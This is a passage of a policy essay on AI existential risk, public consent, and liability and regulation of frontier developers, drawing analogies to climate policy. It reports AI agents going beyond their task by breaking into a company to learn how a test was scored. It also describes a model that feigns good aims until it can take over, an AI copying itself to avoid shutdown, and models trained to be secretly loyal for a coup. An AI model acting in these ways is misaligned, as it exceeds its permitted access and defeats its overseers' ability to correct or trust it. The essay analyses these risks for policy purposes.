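Many people chose milder options when other polls offered them. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30 per cent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people want to stop AI altogether, partly because most think the United States must develop it faster than China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55 per cent said slowing down would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad. These answers are more consistent than they seem, because a person can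 want better AI without wanting one that outperforms every human.

Polls are a weak substitute for a vote. People answer in a few seconds, often about technology they have hardly considered, and their answers don't commit them to anything. The closest thing to a real vote came in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved 40 of 41 measures to limit the building of data centres. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that voters passed about 33 restrictive measures out of roughly 45 on the ballot. Most of these voters were probably not thinking about extinction. In an August survey, opponents of data centres talked mainly about the environment, noise and bills, and only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry.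 The bill to ban superintelligence was still in committee after the election.

Americans also make up only about 4 per cent of humanity, and far less polling is available from elsewhere. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,800 Russian adults that measured worry rather than consent, in which 59 per cent thought fears of AI escaping human control were justified.

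Universal consent may be too much to ask. Nobody held a referendum on cars, and no large project would ever begin if every person had a veto. Delay can also harm people who never agreed to it, such as a patient whose disease AI might have cured. But a person who distrusts cars can at least live on a quiet street, while nobody can opt out of extinction. The patient's interest is also a reason to ask the public, not a reason for a company to decide on the patient's behalf. The polls don't show that people have rejected AI, but they also give no evidence that the public has accepted a risk of extinction to get it. Theusch said of AI that there wasn't "anything I can do to control it".

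### How likely it is that everyone would die

The argument that misaligned AI would cause human extinction has changed little in twenty years. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, found 14 versions of it among 12 speakers. In this argument, AI systems become far more capable than people and pursue aims that don't fit human welfare. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so the systems try to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Most possible aims leave no place for humans, so a sufficiently capable AI displaces people.

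*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* emphasises that the AI would not have to be conscious for any of this to happen, because a system can plan without experiencing anything. Switching it off would not reliably stop it, since a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running.

The weakest step is the claim about most possible aims. Developers train their models on human writing and then reward behaviour that people approve of, which should make some regard for humans much likelier than if aims were picked at random. Those who expect extinction reply that training rewards the appearance of good aims, which a clever system can keep up until it no longer needs to. The Hugging Face attack gives this reply some support, since a few of OpenAI's agents knew they were outside their task and carried on. But the agents broke into the company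 to find out how a test was scored, which is very different from wanting everyone dead.

Even an AI with the wrong aims might let people live. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method for training chatbots from human feedback, has argued that sparing humanity would use so little of a superintelligence's resources that even slight concern for people might be enough. The Earth catches less than a two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that wanted energy could take nearly all of it and leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that a billionaire doesn't give 77 dollars to any stranger who asks, although it is about the same fraction of his fortune. That is a fair reply to an argument that relies only on how little the AI would give up. But billionaires do give some money away, and the reply doesn't address Christiano's claim that the AI might care a little about people.

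Killing everyone would also be difficult. In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that this would be extremely hard, though they couldn't rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. To kill the survivors, an AI would have to find them, and it would need machines that could run without human maintenance. A superintelligence might think of a method that RAND did not consider.

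Most of the probabilities that well-known people have given for an AI catastrophe are not specifically about extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome once AI could outperform humans at everything. The question gave extinction only as an example, so a researcher who feared a permanent dictatorship could have given the same answer as one who feared that everyone would die. The same paper cites Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who spoke of a 20 per cent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, who gave 10 to 25 per cent for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Amodei at greater length, and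 his figure includes harm done by people, organisations and states as well as by the AI itself.

*The three main doctrines* also lists Christiano at 50 per cent, under the heading of human extinction. But in his own breakdown, published in April 2023, he gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, and an 11 per cent chance that a takeover would kill most people. On these figures, a takeover is as likely as not to leave most people alive, and even one that killed most people could leave survivors.

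A few estimates concern the death of every human. Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the risk from present models is low but that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares think this outcome is nearly certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that an AI seeking power poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. More capable systems have appeared since then, and some have actually misbehaved, but none of this shows what a superintelligence would do with people. Extinction is a real possibility, but no estimate of its probability is trustworthy. Disasters that harm some people more than others are probably at least as likely, and Christiano's figures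 suggest that someone can be very worried about AI and still think so.

### If some people survive or win

Human extinction would affect everyone alike, but other existential outcomes need not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people live on without control of their future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential risks.

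The 800,000 survivors of the imaginary disease would include poor people on remote islands and rich people with well-stocked bunkers. If AI systems took control of only some networks, the countries that depended on those networks would suffer most. An accumulative catastrophe would also hit people with weak institutions and few savings first. Human societies would remain on Earth in all of these cases, so Malm and Hornborg's condition would hold and their claim about lifeboats would apply again.

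It applies most strongly when a few people use AI to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described two routes besides a head of government replacing soldiers and officials with obedient AI. An executive or a small group of engineers could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and it would remain loyal to them if armies and ministries later adopted it. Or a company's leaders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, break into networks and design weapons that nobody else could match. From the plotters' point of view, the AI in these scenarios is aligned, because it does what they want.

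Malm and Hornborg wrote that British capitalists "literally pointed steam-power as a weapon" at much of the world, on gunboats and railways from the Niger delta to the Yangzi delta. The people on the gunboats and the people on the shore did not face a common danger. Likewise, a group that used AI to take over a country would not be in the same danger as the people it then ruled.

Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 per cent said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent said they were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News found the same order. But 73 per cent of those in the Quinnipiac poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so many people evidently fear both.

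The two dangers could also combine. A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempts a coup with AI would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily use other people to control it during the coup. If the AI handed over power as instructed, that would be good evidence of its loyalty, but if it didn't, the plotters could end up no safer than the people they had meant to rule.

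## If the danger is shared and the builders are few, who should act and pay?

People who face a common danger don't have to pay equally to prevent it. Chakrabarty accepts the diplomats' formula of "common but differentiated responsibility", which avoids much of the fossil-capital objection because a government can agree that everyone is in danger without agreeing that everyone is equally to blame.

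### How climate policy divides the cost

The formula comes from the United Nations climate convention of 1992, which also mentions countries' "respective capabilities" and says that rich countries should take the lead. It therefore asks more of them for two reasons, that they have emitted more and that they can afford more. Both reasons usually apply to the same countries, but Singapore, for example, is rich and accounts for a tiny share of past emissions. Governments also disagreed about how much blame the words implied. When a similar phrase appeared in a declaration at the same summit, the United States put on record that it accepted no liability.

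The convention listed the countries with extra duties by name, and the list became outdated. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets only for industrialised countries, which is partly why the United States never ratified it. China still had no target when it became the world's largest emitter about a decade later. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target. Governments created a fund in 2022 to help poor countries with climate damage, but by 2025 they had pledged less than a billion dollars to it.

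The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted the polluter-pays principle in 1972, chiefly to stop governments from subsidising pollution controls for domestic factories. People now also use it to mean that polluters should pay for the damage they do. The principle doesn't specify whether the polluter is the oil company or the driver. An oil company can usually pass a carbon tax on to drivers through the price of petrol, but a charge for past emissions is harder to pass on because the company owes the same amount however much it sells today.

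In 2024 Vermont and New York passed laws of this backward-looking kind. They charge fossil fuel producers responsible for more than a billion tonnes of emissions over a set period, and New York aims to collect $75 billion over 25 years. The federal government sued both states in 2025 to block the laws. Such laws depend on knowing how much each company has emitted, and InfluenceMap notes that people bringing legal actions have also used its Carbon Majors database as evidence.

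In a 2025 *Nature* study, Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin showed how a claimant could estimate the financial losses caused by a company's emissions. They ran a simple climate model with and without one company's emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, to find how much those emissions had warmed the world. They then estimated how much hotter that warming had made the five hottest days of the year in each region, and used past data on heat and economic growth to estimate the lost income. They found that Chevron's emissions very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020, and that tropical regions suffered disproportionately.

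The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, and the estimate leaves out floods and rising seas. But the study refutes the excuse that no particular loss can be connected to one company.

### Why AI might suit lawsuits better than a tax

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would tax carbon but hold AI developers liable for harm their systems cause. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he reasons that officials can measure a tonne of carbon dioxide and estimate how much danger it adds, but can't easily trace a flood to a particular tonne. Nobody knows how much risk a given AI training run adds, so that risk would be hard to tax. But if an AI system harms someone, investigators can probably find out which system it was and who made it.

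This works for the Hugging Face attack, which investigators traced to OpenAI's agents. It works less well for gradual disempowerment, in which no single system does the damage. Weil himself gives a similar example. If Meta published a model, Chinese developers learned from it, and OpenAI then rushed out something dangerous, no court would hold Meta liable for speeding up the race.

American law is unclear even about simpler cases. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who pays for damage by a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. The customer's instructions also affect what the agent does. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks that frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies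 hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share.

Strict liability would remove some of the uncertainty, because a victim wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares an agent that escapes its developer's control to a chemical that leaks into a river, for which British law can hold the manufacturer responsible without proof of negligence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that any American state could adopt, would apply strict liability to frontier developers for catastrophic harm. Victims could bring class actions, and developers couldn't use contracts to make them give up that right, according to the institute's summary (2026).

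### Charging for a catastrophe that leaves no claimant

Someone who loses a house to a flood can sue afterwards. If an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. A catastrophe that killed far fewer people could still bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives developers too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes.

Weil proposes making developers pay for near misses. He imagines an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and deceives people into joining it. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

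That award is 200 times the actual harm, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the harm. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness. Weil acknowledges both obstacles and thinks state courts or legislatures could change the rules. The award would also depend heavily on the jury's estimate, and a finding of 0.02 per cent would cut the punitive damages to $200 million. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one system has failed.

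Many risky systems may never lead to a lawsuit. If a developer uses ten systems, each with the same 0.2 per cent risk, and only one has a near miss that reaches court, the developer pays $2 billion for $20 billion of expected harm. The award would have to be ten times larger to cover all of it. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) concedes that its method fails for dangers that are unlikely to give any warning. A system that behaved well until it could take over would be such a danger.

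It also seems odd to give $2 billion to a hundred people for a risk that everyone faced. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil suggests putting part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

The alternative is to charge developers before anything goes wrong. Weil would require them to buy insurance that becomes more expensive as their models become more dangerous. A developer that no insurer would cover could release its model only if it had enough money of its own. No company can insure against extinction, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that the premiums could still act as a tax on creating the risk. That tax would be very large. If each of eight billion lives is valued at only $1 million, the tax on a one in 100,000 chance of extinction would be $80 billion, and on a one in a thousand chance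 it would be $8 trillion. A developer who had to pay that would stop, which may be the right outcome, but a ban would achieve it more directly.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that frontier developers insure one another through a jointly owned non-profit company. If one of them caused more damage than it could pay for, the others would cover the rest. In the earlier case, where five developers take the same gamble and only one is unlucky, the four lucky ones would also have to pay, so each developer would have a reason to care about the others' precautions. This arrangement is also closer to Malm and Hornborg's view than an ordinary lawsuit is, because it assigns the cost to a class of owners.

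Legislators are moving in different directions on AI liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the European Union abandoned a proposed directive on it in early 2025. In the United States, senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Grande (2026) in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that a bill from Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, described in PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), would do nearly the opposite of making the polluter pay, by protecting frontier developers from civil liability for some of the largest harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people.

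### Whom experts hold responsible, and what companies admit

In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated the responsibility of seven groups for each of 24 AI risks, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). They answered in three rounds, and in each later round they could change their ratings after seeing the others' ratings and reasons. The two groups rated most responsible were developers of general-purpose AI, and governments and other rule-makers. Both had a median score of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while members of the public who are affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3. One expert wrote that such people lack "both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks.

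The score combined whether a group ought to act, whether it is able to, and how much it contributes to the harm, whereas the climate convention names responsibilities and capabilities separately. A high score for developers could therefore reflect blame, ability or both, while the experts' comments about governments mostly concern their duty to protect the public. Providers of computing power and data scored comparatively low, even though a chip supplier could stop an industry it doesn't direct. The experts came mostly from Europe and North America, and people who volunteer for such a survey may worry about AI more than their colleagues do.

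A second paper, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), examines whether companies accept the responsibility that the experts assign them. It uses 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including an annual report from each, to record which of the same 24 risks each company acknowledged. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none. The paper estimates that 62 per cent of the largest thousand also acknowledged none.

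Companies were no more likely to acknowledge a risk when experts held them more responsible for it. Of the 13 general-purpose developers among the 100 largest companies, 11 mentioned discrimination and only two mentioned misalignment. None of the 100 mentioned the danger of racing to build AI, or of AI concentrating power in its owners' hands. The 100 include Meta and Google's parent company, and the head of Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement in 2023.

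We can learn little from these results about OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't listed companies and so weren't in the sample. The researchers also collected most of the documents by February 2026, before the summer's incidents. A company's reports may not show whether it is managing a risk. But climate reporting suggests that compulsory disclosure can change behaviour. The paper cites a study which found that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent, compared with similar European ones, after the government made them report those emissions.

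### Rules for a handful of companies

Legislators have started to write rules that apply only to the largest developers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models, identified mainly by the amount of computation used in training, must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order its withdrawal from the European market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue. However, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that events like the Hugging Face attack could go unreported unless regulators interpret the reporting duty according to its purpose.

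New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whereas the European maximum for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion. Illinois also has a law for frontier developers, SB 315. California already requires them to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, though the reports aren't public.

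The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire outside auditors, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of fixing problems. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the one-page document imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of enforcing it.

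Officials have since sounded stricter. Eastland reports that on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers that slow notification and poor repairs "will not be tolerated". The group didn't specify the consequences. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the group was due to consider how existing liability laws apply to AI at its first meeting in late October. It has 120 days to produce a report, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord still had no legal force in early November.

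Congress is considering stronger rules. A draft Senate bill would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic has circulated its own draft, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), which would require outside reviews of the largest developers and override some state laws. Under this draft, the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, so a slow loss of human influence wouldn't qualify.

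### Whether a few companies are easier to control

*Notes from the other existential risk*, written by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, suggests that AI might be the more manageable problem. Climate change has billions of emitters, while AI has a handful of frontier developers and perhaps a dozen or two countries that matter. Regulators can inspect six companies much more easily than they can change how billions of people heat their homes.

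The best precedent is the treaty that saved the ozone layer. A small number of chemical companies made most of the gases destroying it, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production. They gave poorer countries ten more years to comply, and later set up a fund to help them. But DuPont could expect to sell substitutes for the gases it gave up, while frontier developers have no obvious substitute to sell if a government tells them to stop making their models more capable. They also promise cures for diseases, and the essay notes that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer.

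AI companies can also resist control more easily because there are so few of them. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups organise more easily than large ones, because each member has enough at stake to make the effort worthwhile. Six chief executives can meet the president in one room, something the many people who would share the risk can't do. OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability shield shows how a developer can use that advantage. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, worries instead that companies will use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

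Governments have their own reasons to go easy on developers. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A report summarised in IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* argues that the US government will have to rely on the companies' assurances until it can assess advanced models itself. If a government took over the developers, lawsuits would be even less useful, since many governments are immune from them and officials don't pay damages themselves. Lawsuits against fossil fuel producers already face this problem, because states own most of the largest ones.

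Both views are partly right, because they concern different stages of regulation. A rule is easier to enforce when it covers few companies, but those companies can make it harder to pass. The ozone treaty suggests that governments can overcome that resistance when the companies have something else to sell. Most of the power to act on AI lies with the US government and, to a lesser extent, China's. Any country can start cutting its own emissions without them, but a country without a frontier AI developer has no dangerous training runs to stop.

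### What everyone else can ask for

Countries without frontier developers still have customers those developers want. The European Union can order a model off its market even if an American company built it, and smaller countries could get some of the same influence by adopting common rules. Any of these countries can require prompt notice when an agent breaks into one of their systems, which Australia didn't get from OpenAI. Weil also suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's court judgments. Without such treaties, a victim in a country where the developer owns nothing might win a case but never collect.

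Vanuatu, a Pacific state of about 300,000 people, led a campaign that got the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what governments owe one another over climate change. In 2025 the court advised that countries have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate and may owe reparations if they breach it. The opinion isn't binding, but claimants can cite it. The General Assembly could ask the court a similar question about governments that let AI developers impose risks on people abroad.

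Countries can also ask for money and expertise to protect themselves. Climate campaigners long treated adaptation as surrender, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, and poor countries suffered for it. The essay quotes researchers at GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, who argue that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as developers multiply, so societies should also prepare for the results. Better-defended power grids and hospitals would help against an accumulative catastrophe, but much less against a superintelligence trying to kill everyone.

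The public's priorities may differ from those of the people who warn about extinction. In an Anthropic survey that the essay cites, 64 per cent of people were worried about losing jobs to AI and 27 per cent about misaligned AI. At a recent UN meeting on AI governance, the loudest applause was for a call to address AI's effects on children. If developers and their governments want other countries to support rules against catastrophe, they may also have to offer something on jobs and children.

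Countries without developers would also have duties under such a bargain. Weil warns that strict liability in one country could drive AI development to another with weaker laws, so each country that agreed not to offer weaker laws would make the rules harder to escape. The bargain would also have to cover new developers as they appeared, or it would repeat Kyoto's mistake. The EU's computation threshold applies to any company that trains a large enough model, including future companies.
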